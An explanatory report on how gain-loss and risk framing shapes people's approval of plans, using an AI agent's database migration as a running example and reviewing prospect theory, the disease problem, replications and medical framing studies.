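# How Gain-Loss and Risk Framing Affects the Approval of Proposed Plans

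## What a framing effect is and what an approver decides

A framing effect is a change in people's judgments or choices caused by a change in how outcomes are described, while the outcomes themselves stay the same. In an invented case, which this report calls the example plan, an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer) proposes to move 1,000 customer databases. The company would lose 2% of them in the move, or 5% over the next year if they stayed where they are. The agent can write "980 databases will be safe" or "20 databases will be lost". Anyone who knows that there are 1,000 databases, and that each one either survives or does not, can derive either sentence from the other. A manager who would approve the plan after reading the first sentence but refuse it after reading the second shows a framing effect. The agent is the proposer, the party that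 puts forward a plan and describes its outcomes, and the manager is the approver, who accepts or rejects the plan.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman brought the subject to wide attention with *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). They reported that people's preferences reversed in choices about money, some hypothetical and some real, and in a disease problem that described the same outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost. Most experiments since then have also used medicine, money or hypothetical choices. Few researchers have studied people who approve plans written by AI systems, and their work is recent.

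### Equivalent frames and emphasis frames

A framing effect violates description invariance, the principle that equivalent formulations of a problem should produce the same order of preference. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe this principle as an assumption of the rational theory of choice. If an approver prefers moving the databases to leaving them when the agent reports how many would survive, the approver should still prefer moving them when the agent reports how many would be lost. Hardly anyone would dispute this after seeing the two descriptions side by side. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) concluded that people obey invariance when they can easily see that it applies, and often violate it otherwise. It is harder to see for an approver, who normally reads one description and has to construct the other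 unaided. Whether it is irrational to respond to the wording is disputed, since a proposer's choice of words may itself carry information.

Invariance applies only to equivalent frames, which are descriptions that imply each other. In 2004 the political scientist James Druckman distinguished these from emphasis frames, which stress some true facts over others. "The move cuts losses from 5% to 2%" and "the move will destroy 20 customer databases" are both true of the example plan. But someone who reads only the second description can't work out the 5% figure, and so lacks the main reason to approve. An approver can therefore respond differently to the two descriptions without being inconsistent. An approver can convert one equivalent frame into the other with arithmetic, but one who suspects an emphasis frame has to find out what the proposer left out.

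In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of the field, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that researchers have no single agreed definition of a frame. They also point out that every message must take one form and not another. A proposer can therefore choose among frames but cannot submit a plan without one.

### Expected value and prospect theory

An approver can compare the options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. The comparison comes out the same whether databases are described as "safe" or "lost". If each of the 1,000 databases has a 0.02 chance of being lost in the move, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 databases. If they stay in place, it is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, so moving them saves 30 more databases in expectation. An approver may still have good reasons to choose the option with the higher expected loss,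 for instance if the 20 databases lost in the move would include the one belonging to the company's largest customer.

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky first published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people actually choose. It divides a choice into two phases. In the framing phase a person forms a picture of the acts and outcomes. In the valuation phase the person puts a value on each option as pictured and chooses accordingly. Outcomes enter the valuation as gains or losses from a reference point, the state that the person treats as zero, and not as final totals. With the median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, the value v of a gain or loss x is:

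v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

The exponent below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before. The multiplier 2.25 expresses loss aversion, so a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.

The psychologists estimated these numbers from choices about dollars, so applying them to databases can only illustrate the mechanism. If a reader takes "980 will be safe" as a gain counted from zero, the move has a value of 980^0.88, or about 429. If the reader takes "20 will be lost" as a loss from the 1,000 that exist today, the value is −2.25 × 20^0.88, or about −31. On its own, the plan looks like a benefit in one description and a harm in the other. Staying has a value of about 417 when described as "950 will be safe", which is 12 below the move, and about −70 when described as "50 will be lost",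 which is 39 below the move. Loss wording therefore makes the plan look worse when the description leaves out the alternative, but makes its advantage over staying look more than three times as large when the description includes it.

Prospect theory also replaces stated probabilities with decision weights. For a probability p the weighting function is:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

The median value of c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 5% chance of a loss, the numerator is 0.05^0.69 = 0.127 and the denominator is (0.127 + 0.965)^(1/0.69) = 1.136, so w(0.05) = 0.11. A person who fits the formula therefore gives a 5% risk a weight of about 0.11, while someone calculating expected value would use 0.05. The same calculation would be unreliable for the move's 2% risk. Tversky and Kahneman found that the formula is a reasonable approximation between 5% and 95%, and they warned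 that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

A gamble with a single nonzero outcome has the value w(p) × v(x). With several outcomes, the 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities. For example, if a die pays $2, $4 or $6 when it lands on the matching even number, the chance of winning at least $4 is 1/3 and the chance of winning more is 1/6, so the weight on the $4 prize is w(1/3) − w(1/6). Weights for losses are calculated the same way, starting from the worst loss.

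The data behind the formulas came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts for a flat $25. The median student valued a 10% chance of $50 at $9, although its expected value is $5, and accepted an even chance of losing $100 only when the possible win reached about $202. Tversky and Kahneman found a fourfold pattern in these choices. People avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a loss is likely or a gain is unlikely. The full pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students.

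That is a small and unusual sample, though the authors cite other experiments with the same pattern, including one on oil executives. The more serious gap for anyone studying proposals is in the framing phase, for which Tversky and Kahneman wrote that no formal theory was available. The equations apply only once a person has adopted a reference point, and they don't predict which reference point a given sentence will produce. The figures of 429 and −31 above therefore depend on an assumption about how readers interpret the words.

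### Risky-choice, attribute and goal framing

Early studies gave conflicting results about whether positive or negative wording has more influence. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (1998) that researchers had been using the word "framing" for different manipulations that set off different psychological processes. They divided the experiments into three types.

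Risky-choice framing describes a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble in terms of either gains or losses, and the wording affects people's willingness to take the risk. For the databases, an agent might offer one method that is certain to save 980 and another with a 98% chance of saving all 1,000 and a 2% chance of saving none. Both save 980 in expectation. In loss wording, the approver chooses between losing 20 for certain and taking a 2% chance of losing all 1,000. Under the fourfold pattern, people tend to avoid risk both when gains are likely and when losses are unlikely. The pattern therefore favors the sure method in either version, and changing the wording need not reverse the choice.

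Attribute framing affects how people evaluate an object or event. It describes one feature of a single option in positive or negative terms. For example, the agent could report a 98% success rate or a 2% failure rate for the move. Goal framing affects how persuasive a message is. The agent could write "approve the move and we keep 30 databases that we would otherwise lose", or "refuse the move and we lose 30 databases that we could have kept". Both are arguments for approving the move, but the first emphasizes the benefit of approving and the second emphasizes the loss from refusing.

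Most proposals describe one course of action, so attribute and goal framing fit them more closely than risky-choice framing. Risky-choice experiments, in which people choose between a sure option and a gamble, apply directly only when a proposer offers such a pair or when the approver sees refusal as the safe choice and the plan as the gamble.

### The approval decision

In an approval decision, a proposer describes a plan, and an approver reads the description and answers yes, no or revise. In the standard laboratory problem, by contrast, an experimenter with no stake in the answer describes two options, stipulates their probabilities, usually makes their expected values equal, and asks for a choice. Neither option is a mistake under those conditions, and a difference in answers between wordings is the evidence of a framing effect.

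An approver typically gets a full description of only one option. The other option is to refuse, which has consequences the proposer may not mention, such as the loss of 50 databases in the example plan. The probabilities are the proposer's estimates and can be wrong, and the proposer usually wants approval. The options' expected values usually differ, so a frame can lead the approver to choose the worse option as well as to choose inconsistently. Unlike a participant in the laboratory problem, an approver can also ask for revisions. For example, an approver who dislikes a 2% loss can ask for a backup before the move.

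*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports one of the few experiments in which people were given an AI agent's plan before the agent carried it out. In a simulation, 248 online participants worked through six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, with plans drafted by GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards. About half of them could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps, while the others could not change the plan.

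One task required two currency transactions, but the draft plan put both into a single step. Because the agent performed one action per step, it missed a transaction every time the plan went through unedited. In the two groups that could not edit the plan, 89% and 80% of participants trusted it to give a correct outcome. When participants could edit it, its average quality rating rose only slightly, from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 on a five-point scale. On the three tasks where the draft had been correct, editing lowered the rating from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. He and colleagues did not vary how the plans described their outcomes, and participants rated their trust in the plans rather than accepting or rejecting them. The experiment therefore gives some indication of how well people judge plans, but it does not measure framing effects.

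### Plan approval and permission prompts

Software agents ask for consent at two points. In plan approval, the user decides on a whole multi-step plan before the agent carries it out. A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action just before it happens. Coding agents can offer both. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes how the company's agent explores the code and drafts a plan for the user's approval before it edits anything. xAI recommends this for ambiguous or high-impact work and advises users to skip it for obvious fixes.

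With plan approval, the manager in the example decides once whether the move should go ahead. If the agent used only permission prompts, it would ask before running a copying script and again before deleting an old database, and the manager could approve every request without considering the loss of 20 databases. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more about such requests. Their decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, its fit with the task, their familiarity with the agent, and the environment it ran in. The paper recommends that tools let users reject one action without rejecting the entire approach, because a user who blocks one deletion may still want the rest of the migration.

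Plans and permission prompts also differ in how much there is to frame. A plan can describe its outcomes in words the proposer chooses, but many permission prompts describe no outcome. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products ask only whether to allow an action, and others print the raw command. Rarer kinds of approval come with summaries of changes or abstract plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Such a prompt contains little that could be worded as a gain or a loss, unless the agent adds a sentence about the command's effects.

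Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and automatic review by a language model, which gave them little transparency or control.

Users seem to be more suspicious of plans than of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic concedes, so the low rate alone does not prove that users are inattentive. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual prompts with automatic review, and it did not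 run the same test on plans. The 39% may also include many users who wanted a change to the plan and would have approved the next draft.

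## A sure result against a gamble, in lives saved or lives lost

Nobody varied the wording of the plans behind Anthropic's rejection rates, so we cannot use those rates to isolate the effect of wording. The standard test is a disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would kill 600 people, and they chose between two programs. They had to assume that the stated consequences were exact scientific estimates. One group read the consequences as lives saved and the other as deaths.

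| Wording | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that no people will be saved | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will die | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, and the two gambles are also equivalent. Every option leaves 200 survivors on average, so neither the sure program nor the gamble is a mistake. Although only the wording differed, 72% of the group that read about lives saved chose the sure program, while 78% of the group that read about lives lost chose the gamble.

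### How prospect theory produces the reversal

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates put the exponent for gains at 0.88. A reader who counts lives saved as gains would then value the sure program, which saves 200 people, at 200^0.88, or about 106. Saving all 600 is worth 600^0.88, or about 278, which is less than three times 106 because of diminishing sensitivity. A one-third chance of saving everyone is therefore worth about 93, so the reader picks the sure program.

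For a reader who counts deaths as losses, the same curve makes the gamble more attractive. The sure program feels like a loss of 400^0.88, or about 195, and the gamble like a loss of two-thirds of 278, or about 186, so the reader chooses the gamble. Probability weighting widens this gap, since a 2/3 chance of a loss gets a weight of only 0.56, which cuts the 186 to 157. It hardly affects the lives-saved wording, where a 1/3 chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.34.

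In these equations, diminishing sensitivity produces the reversal, although writers often attribute it to loss aversion. The loss-aversion multiplier of 2.25 applies to both loss options, raising 195 and 186 to 439 and 418, so their order doesn't change. Taken literally, the equations also imply that everyone with these parameters chooses alike. In 1981, however, 28% of the people who read about lives saved chose the gamble, and 22% of those who read about deaths chose the sure program.

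### How large and how reliable the effect is

Researchers usually report the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled 230 effect sizes from 136 papers and nearly 30,000 people, and found an average of 0.31. That average covers many designs, some of them very different from the disease problem. Journals also tend to publish significant results, which can inflate an average, so Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended the analysis in 2018 with a correction for this bias. Their estimate was 0.52, higher than the 1998 figure, although such a correction would normally lower the estimate. Their estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the task's design.

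Replications that count every result give firmer evidence. In the Many Labs project of 2014, 36 teams gave people the disease problem and together found a d of 0.60. Gaines (2025) points out in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* that this is well below the effect found in 1981, since the 99% confidence interval runs from 53% to 67% of the original effect's size.

A 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modeled on the disease problem found that 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points. In 2022 Michael DeKay and colleagues ran many small studies that varied what was at stake (human lives, animals, crops or money), how much of it, the probabilities and the layout. The gap averaged about 26 points and held up under almost all of these changes. The 1981 paper reported a gap of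 50 points, roughly twice what the later work found.

During the pandemic, researchers repeated the problem with people who had a real disease on their minds. In a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, Im and Chen found an effect about as large as the one in Many Labs. According to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, the size of the effect varied by country but not with people's trust in their government and health system.

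Gaines got a different result. In the autumn of 2020, 1,000 Americans imagined they were in charge of their state's pandemic policy. Ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and the two options for loosening them had the same odds as in 1981. The share choosing the sure option differed by about 5 percentage points between the lives-saved and deaths wordings, a difference that was not statistically significant.

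The effect can persist when a problem is real and serious. Gaines collected 11 other estimates from 2020, and most were at least as large as the Many Labs one. Among Gaines's own participants, the gap was about 20 points for those who knew someone who had died of COVID and 6 points for those who did not, though the first group had only 134 people. Gaines also used different wording, in which the sure option would "save 200 of those 600 people", and this makes the other 400 easier to notice. Gaines doubts that the wording is the main reason the results differ from the 1981 figures, because the difference was largest among people who read about deaths.

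Professionals also respond to the wording. In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) tested 1,337 Norwegians in four experiments, with samples of financial advisers, municipal leaders, hospital leaders, and employees and managers in general. The first three groups read problems from their own work, about pension investments or layoffs. In every experiment, people leaned further toward the gamble in the loss wording, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, which is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. A Bayesian analysis of the same data weakly favored no effect in three of the four experiments.

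Each of these professionals answered both wordings, so some may have noticed that the two versions matched and kept their answers consistent. The study therefore can't show that professionals are less susceptible to framing than other people. Reyna and colleagues reported in 2014 that intelligence agents showed larger framing effects than college students. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between people deciding for themselves and people deciding for a client or colleague, which matters because approvers often act for an employer.

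In the usual design, each participant reads only one version, so the group percentages only set limits on how many people a change of wording would affect. If 63% choose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, at least 22% of people would answer differently under the other wording. If nobody switches in the unexpected direction, 41% would take the sure option either way and 37% would gamble either way, so the wording would make no difference to 78%. The same calculation for the 1981 experiment gives 50% unaffected.

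It is hard to tell in advance whose choices will change with the wording. In *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, the share choosing the gamble rose from 40% in the gain wording to 60% in the loss wording, but none of five questionnaires on thinking style and attitude to risk predicted who would choose inconsistently.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices. Kühberger and colleagues compared real and hypothetical payoffs in 2002 and found the usual pattern only with larger sums, while with small sums people gambled under either framing.

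### What happens when part of the gamble is missing

Prospect theory assigns an outcome of zero a value of zero. Deleting the words "2/3 chance that no people will be saved" should therefore change nothing, because that part adds 2/3 × 0 to the value of the gamble.

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, predicts that deleting the zero outcome from the gamble removes the effect. According to the theory, people take in exact numbers but prefer to decide from the simplest gist that separates the options. In the lives-saved version, the gist is a choice between "some people will be saved" and "some will be saved or none will". Some is better than none, so people choose the sure program. In the deaths version, the choice is between "some will die" and "some will die or none will", so people gamble for the chance that nobody dies. Without the zero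 outcome, both options reduce to "some", and people fall back on the numbers, which are equal. Deleting the other outcome instead leaves only the contrast between some and none, so the effect should grow.

Kühberger and Tanner tested this in 2010 with 558 people and four environmental problems, including contaminated water and a fish disease. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) included the same deletions in an experiment with 1,697 American adults. The table gives the share of choices that went to the gamble, first in the lives-saved or gain wording and then in the deaths or loss wording.

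| Description of the gamble | Kühberger and Tanner | DeKay |
|---|---|---|
| Classic, both outcomes | 30% and 61% | 24% and 48% |
| Zero outcome deleted | 52% and 48% | 37% and 30% |
| Non-zero outcome deleted | 23% and 78% | 11% and 82% |

The results follow fuzzy-trace theory closely. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the main findings with 1,119 Chinese participants. The findings also held in two further experiments, which varied the probability of the good outcome (25%, 47% or 72%) and made the gamble's expected value about 20% higher or lower than the sure option's. These conditions are closer to those of real proposals.

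Reyna (2023) argues in *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals* that the deletion results refute the curves of prospect theory but not its reference point, because people still have to see an outcome as a gain or a loss before "some" and "none" can move them toward the sure option or the gamble.

However, the deletions also make the gamble's description incomplete, which allows another explanation. "A 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved" omits what happens otherwise. In the classic version, only the sure program is incomplete, since "200 people will be saved" omits the other 400. The psychologists Tombu and Mandel based their explicated valence account on that difference. They proposed that people prefer a description with only good news to a mixed one, and a mixed one to a description with only bad news. In the classic version, "200 people will be saved" is all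 good and "400 people will die" is all bad, while the gamble is mixed whether it is worded as lives saved or lives lost.

DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested this idea by writing nine pairs of options in each wording, with the good half, the bad half or both halves of each option. Comparing every gain version with every loss version gave 81 variants of the framing effect, and some of these reversed the usual effect. DeKay later found the same. In the "saved" wording, 62% of people gambled when the choice was between "400 will not be saved" and a 1/3 chance of saving everyone. In the "die" wording, only 21% gambled when the choice was between "200 will not die" and a 2/3 chance that everyone dies. In these versions, which half of each option was mentioned mattered more than whether the wording used "saved" or "die".

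### Whether people read "200" as "at least 200"

David Mandel has also argued that the reversal may be sensible. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the sure program better than the gamble on average, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, which would make it worse. People who switch would then be responding to different expected outcomes.

To test this, Mandel added the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure program when it was described as saving 200 people and 26% when it was described as letting 400 die. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. However, each condition had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

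In *Exactly*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated Mandel's procedure with about 98 people per condition. They still found a strong framing effect when the text said "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been running a version with that word in class every year. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. Mandel published a reply that disputed parts of the replication.

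Some people read the numbers as minimums, as Mandel showed by asking them. This reading may enlarge the effect in some versions, but a gap of 38 points among students who saw the word "exactly" is too large for it to be the main explanation. Adding "exactly" to a plan is unlikely to remove the framing effect.

### What remains when nothing is missing

All of these rivals to prospect theory, in their usual forms, predict no effect when the text gives both halves of both options, for example "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Earlier studies mostly found none, but they typically had fewer than 100 people in these conditions, while DeKay had 477. People chose the gamble 25.0% of the time in the gain wording and 34.9% in the loss wording. This 10-point gap is less than half the 24-point gap in the classic version, but it was statistically reliable and appeared in three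 of the four scenarios. Leaving out half of the sure option therefore seems to account for more than half of the classic effect, and the gain or loss wording for the rest.

DeKay could explain the remainder by changing one assumption of the explicated valence account. If an all-good description scores +1 and an all-bad one −1, a complete description of the sure option should score 0 in either wording. But the choices fit better if "200 saved and 400 not saved" scores +0.39 and "400 die and 200 do not die" scores −0.39. This difference arises if people find "400 people will not be saved" less bad than "no people will be saved". DeKay did not plan this version before the experiment, so it calls for caution, but it also fit the 2024 data better than the other versions of the account and of fuzzy-trace theory.

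People may also differ in how they decide. In *Formal Models of Differential Framing Effects in Decision Making Under Risk*, Huizenga, Zadelaar and colleagues (2023) turned four theories into equations and estimated which best described each participant. Most participants fit a hybrid of fuzzy-trace theory and lexicographic theory, which holds that people compare options one feature at a time. A sizable minority fit either fuzzy-trace theory alone or the 1992 version of prospect theory.

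Reyna objects that the hybrid takes its prediction of a framing effect from fuzzy-trace theory, which therefore deserves some of the credit for the hybrid's success. She also points out that the youngest children in the study responded to the quantities and made much the same choices in both wordings, and that the framing effect emerged with age. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this pattern because adults rely more on gist. Prospect theory can describe the change with new parameters but does not explain it.

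Another proposed explanation, query theory, is that the frame changes the order in which reasons come to mind. *A meta analysis of query theory* combined 27 papers on several kinds of decision and found that the frame changes this order (d = 0.34) and that the change explains part of the frame's influence on choices. This mechanism could operate alongside any of the others.

Prospect theory describes fairly well how readers respond to a proposal in the classic wording. It predicts their responses poorly once the proposer adds or removes parts of the description, because its equations don't account for most of those edits.

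### Approvals that have this form

An approver faces a version of the disease problem when a proposer offers a safe plan that achieves part of the goal and a risky plan that achieves all of it or nothing. Suppose a fault has damaged 600 of the example company's 1,000 customer databases. The agent can restore 200 of them from an old backup, or attempt a repair that has a 1/3 chance of recovering all 600 and a 2/3 chance of destroying them. If the agent writes that the backup "recovers 200 databases", more managers will probably choose the backup. If it writes that the backup "loses 400 databases", more will probably choose the repair. If the gap were 22 to 26 points, as in surveys about lives, crops and money, about one manager in four would decide differently depending on the wording. Those surveys did not test plans from AI agents.

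Layoff decisions can take the same form, as in Mayiwar's problems for municipal and hospital leaders. A team with a faulty software release can also face this kind of choice. It can withdraw the release and lose the new features for certain, or try to repair it while it runs.

A single plan has this form only if refusing it leads to a known result. The original example plan does not qualify, because the company expects to lose an uncertain number of databases whether it moves them or leaves them. If a contract were about to end and the company knew it would lose exactly 50 databases by staying, refusal would be the sure option. The agent could then describe refusal as keeping 950 databases or as losing 50, and the second description would make a risky move look more attractive.

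The probabilities in software plans are also usually far from 1/3. The fourfold pattern predicts that the effect reverses when the chance of a gain or loss is low, but the 1999 meta-analysis found no reversal. In *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, people played a money game in which they kept or lost a starting sum, and they showed a framing effect only when the chance of keeping it was high. A plan with a 98% chance of success is closer to that high-probability condition, so framing could still shift approvals. However, an effect measured at 1/3 is a weak basis for predicting the size of that shift.

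The safe plan makes the number saved certain, but not who is saved. Kühberger (2021), in *Risky choice framing by experience*, observes that saving 200 of 600 people "for sure" still leaves each person with a 1/3 chance of survival. Similarly, a manager who approves the backup doesn't know whether any particular customer's database will be restored until the agent lists which 200 it can restore. If the largest customer's database is not among them, the repair may be the better choice under either wording.

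## Survival rates and death rates as descriptions of one proposal

Most proposals describe a single plan, and the proposer can use attribute framing by giving either its success rate or its failure rate. People usually rate an option higher when it is described in positive terms. Researchers have studied this effect mostly with consumer products and with medical treatments, which doctors can describe by survival or death rates. Developers face the same choice when they report an AI system's accuracy or its error rate.

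### Surgery or radiation for lung cancer

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read how many patients would be alive at given times, and others read how many would be dead.

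| Out of 100 patients | After treatment | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 alive, 10 dead | 68 alive, 32 dead | 34 alive, 66 dead |
| Radiation | 100 alive, 0 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

Surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years than radiation does, so a sensible person could choose either. Tversky worked on this experiment and later described it with Kahneman in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. They report that 82% chose surgery after reading the survival figures and 56% after reading the death figures. Those percentages come from 583 of the 1,153 participants. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, give overall figures of 75% and 58%, which probably include other versions of the task. The gap is 26 or 17 percentage points, depending on which versions one counts.

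The effect was at least as large among experienced physicians and business students with statistical training as among patients. *Puzzle*, a retelling on the website Statistics.com, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery when given survival figures and 50% when given death figures. Physicians know that 10% mortality means 90% survival, but evidently many did not convert one figure to the other before choosing.

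McNeil and colleagues also varied two things that changed the information readers received, not just its framing. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the text named the treatments, and also when it gave life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive at each date. Readers who see the name can draw on what they already know about surgery. Life expectancy includes the years after the fifth, when surgery has its advantage. If deaths fall evenly between the dates in the table, 100 surgery patients live a total of about 283 years during the first five years and 100 radiation patients about 287, so the case for surgery depends on the 12 extra people who are still alive after five years.

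### Why survival figures favored the riskier treatment

Positive wording moved people toward the safe program in the disease problem, but toward surgery, the treatment that can kill immediately, in the lung cancer problem. Researchers call this a reverse pattern, but it is less strange than that label suggests, since radiation is hardly a sure option when 78 of 100 patients die within five years. According to Tversky and Kahneman, cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%, so radiation's main advantage is more noticeable when the figures are given as deaths.

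Their 1992 value formula can produce this reversal. In survival wording, it gives radiation an advantage of about 5 for the difference between 90 and 100 people surviving treatment, and surgery an advantage of about 7 for the difference between 22 and 34 people alive after five years. In death wording, radiation's early advantage is about 17 and surgery's later advantage is about 14. A reader who compares only these two dates would therefore choose surgery in survival wording and radiation in death wording. A reader who also counts the one-year figures would prefer radiation in both, though by a much larger margin in death wording. The formula explains the majority's choice of surgery only if people gave the one-year figures little weight.

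Macchi and Zulato suspected a simpler cause, that people misread the death figures. Each number in the table is a running total, so the 32 people dead after one year include the 10 who died during treatment. But in conversation, listeners expect each new number to add something. A reader who treats the figures as separate groups gets 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths from surgery and 0 + 23 + 78 = 101 from radiation, which makes radiation look better in the long run when it is actually worse. Readers are unlikely to make this mistake with survival figures, because nobody would add the people alive after one year to the people alive after five.

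Three experiments with Italian participants tested this idea. In the second and third, some people read death counts that could be added together without counting anyone twice, such as 10 during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. The last experiment also had a third format, which gave the deaths within each interval. The table shows the share of participants who chose surgery.

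| Experiment | How the text gave the figures | Survival wording | Death wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (150 students) | Running totals | 81% | 20% |
| 2 (90 of 180 students) | Running totals | 64% | 22% |
| 2 (the other 90) | Numbers that add up | 73% | 71% |
| 3 (430 people online) | Running totals | Not tested | 17% |
| 3 | Numbers that add up | Not tested | 69% |
| 3 | Deaths in each interval | Not tested | 59% |

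The first experiment included 50 medical students and 50 statistics students, and both groups showed the effect. Several participants noticed that the deaths added up to more than 100 but still chose a treatment. In the third experiment, 52% of those who read running totals said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those who read the other two formats. Of the 117 people who chose radiation after reading running totals, 45% cited its long-term results, which were worse. Another 38% cited its real advantage, that nobody dies during treatment, which is the reason Tversky and Kahneman had in mind.

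This is good evidence that misreading can produce a large shift, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributes. Only 45 people read each wording of the format that adds up in the second experiment, so the 2-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −16 to +21 points. That excludes the 26-point gap from 1982 but not the 17-point one. Most of the American participants in 1982 still chose surgery after reading death figures, while only about a fifth of the Italians did, which suggests that misreading was more common in the Italian experiments. Two earlier studies that gave deaths by interval had conflicting results on whether a framing effect remained. Macchi and Zulato also accept that people may have invented their reasons after choosing.

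### Other treatments and real patients

A systematic review published in 2003 brought together 40 experiments on the framing of health decisions, 24 of them about treatments. People were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures as when they read death figures, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.39 to 1.64. If half of the readers chose surgery after death figures, for example, about three-quarters would choose it after survival figures. The reviewers found less obvious effects for vaccination and health habits. They also found that the evidence for framing became less convincing, though it did not disappear, in the better-conducted studies and those that examined actual decisions. (The review covered relative against absolute risk reductions as well, but that comparison changes the baseline and raises separate problems.)

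The effect also occurs when a problem gives a single success or failure rate, so that readers have no running totals across dates to misread. Peng, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, divided 500 undergraduates among five medical problems, each in a positive and a negative version. All five problems produced significant framing effects, including one that described a drug by how often it worked or failed.

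Even so, death figures can be harder to use. In *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) showed graphs of the results of preventive surgery to 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. One group saw curves for the share of patients still alive over time, another saw curves for the share who had died, and a third saw both. Participants then had to read single points off the curves and compare one curve with another. Those who saw only the mortality curves made more mistakes than either of the other groups.

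In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people chose surgery more often when they read survival probabilities, with or without death probabilities, than when they read only death probabilities. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which participants found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable after negative wording than after positive or mixed wording. The mixed descriptions did not produce answers halfway between the other two, which suggests that death figures have a distinct effect when given alone. Difficulty in understanding them may be part of the reason.

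### Good words and good associations

In *When not to accentuate the positive*, Freling, Vincent and Henard (2014) collected 107 articles on attribute framing and complained that a lack of theory had held the field back. The standard explanation is the associative account, which Levin and colleagues built into their classification of framing effects. On this account, a positive label leads people to encode the object in positive terms. "75% success" brings favorable thoughts to mind, "25% failure" brings unfavorable ones, and people evaluate the object accordingly. This can happen even if they understand the number correctly and have no desire to take a risk.

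Kreiner and Gamliel, in *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing*, compare this with an attention account, in which people focus on the outcomes that the text mentions and neglect the others. The two are hard to separate, since a person thinking about failures is also attending to them. The wording may also convey information. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, found that inferences from the choice of words were enough to produce a framing effect, and that blocking those inferences may remove it. For instance, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that "75% lean" may imply that ground beef is usually less lean than that.

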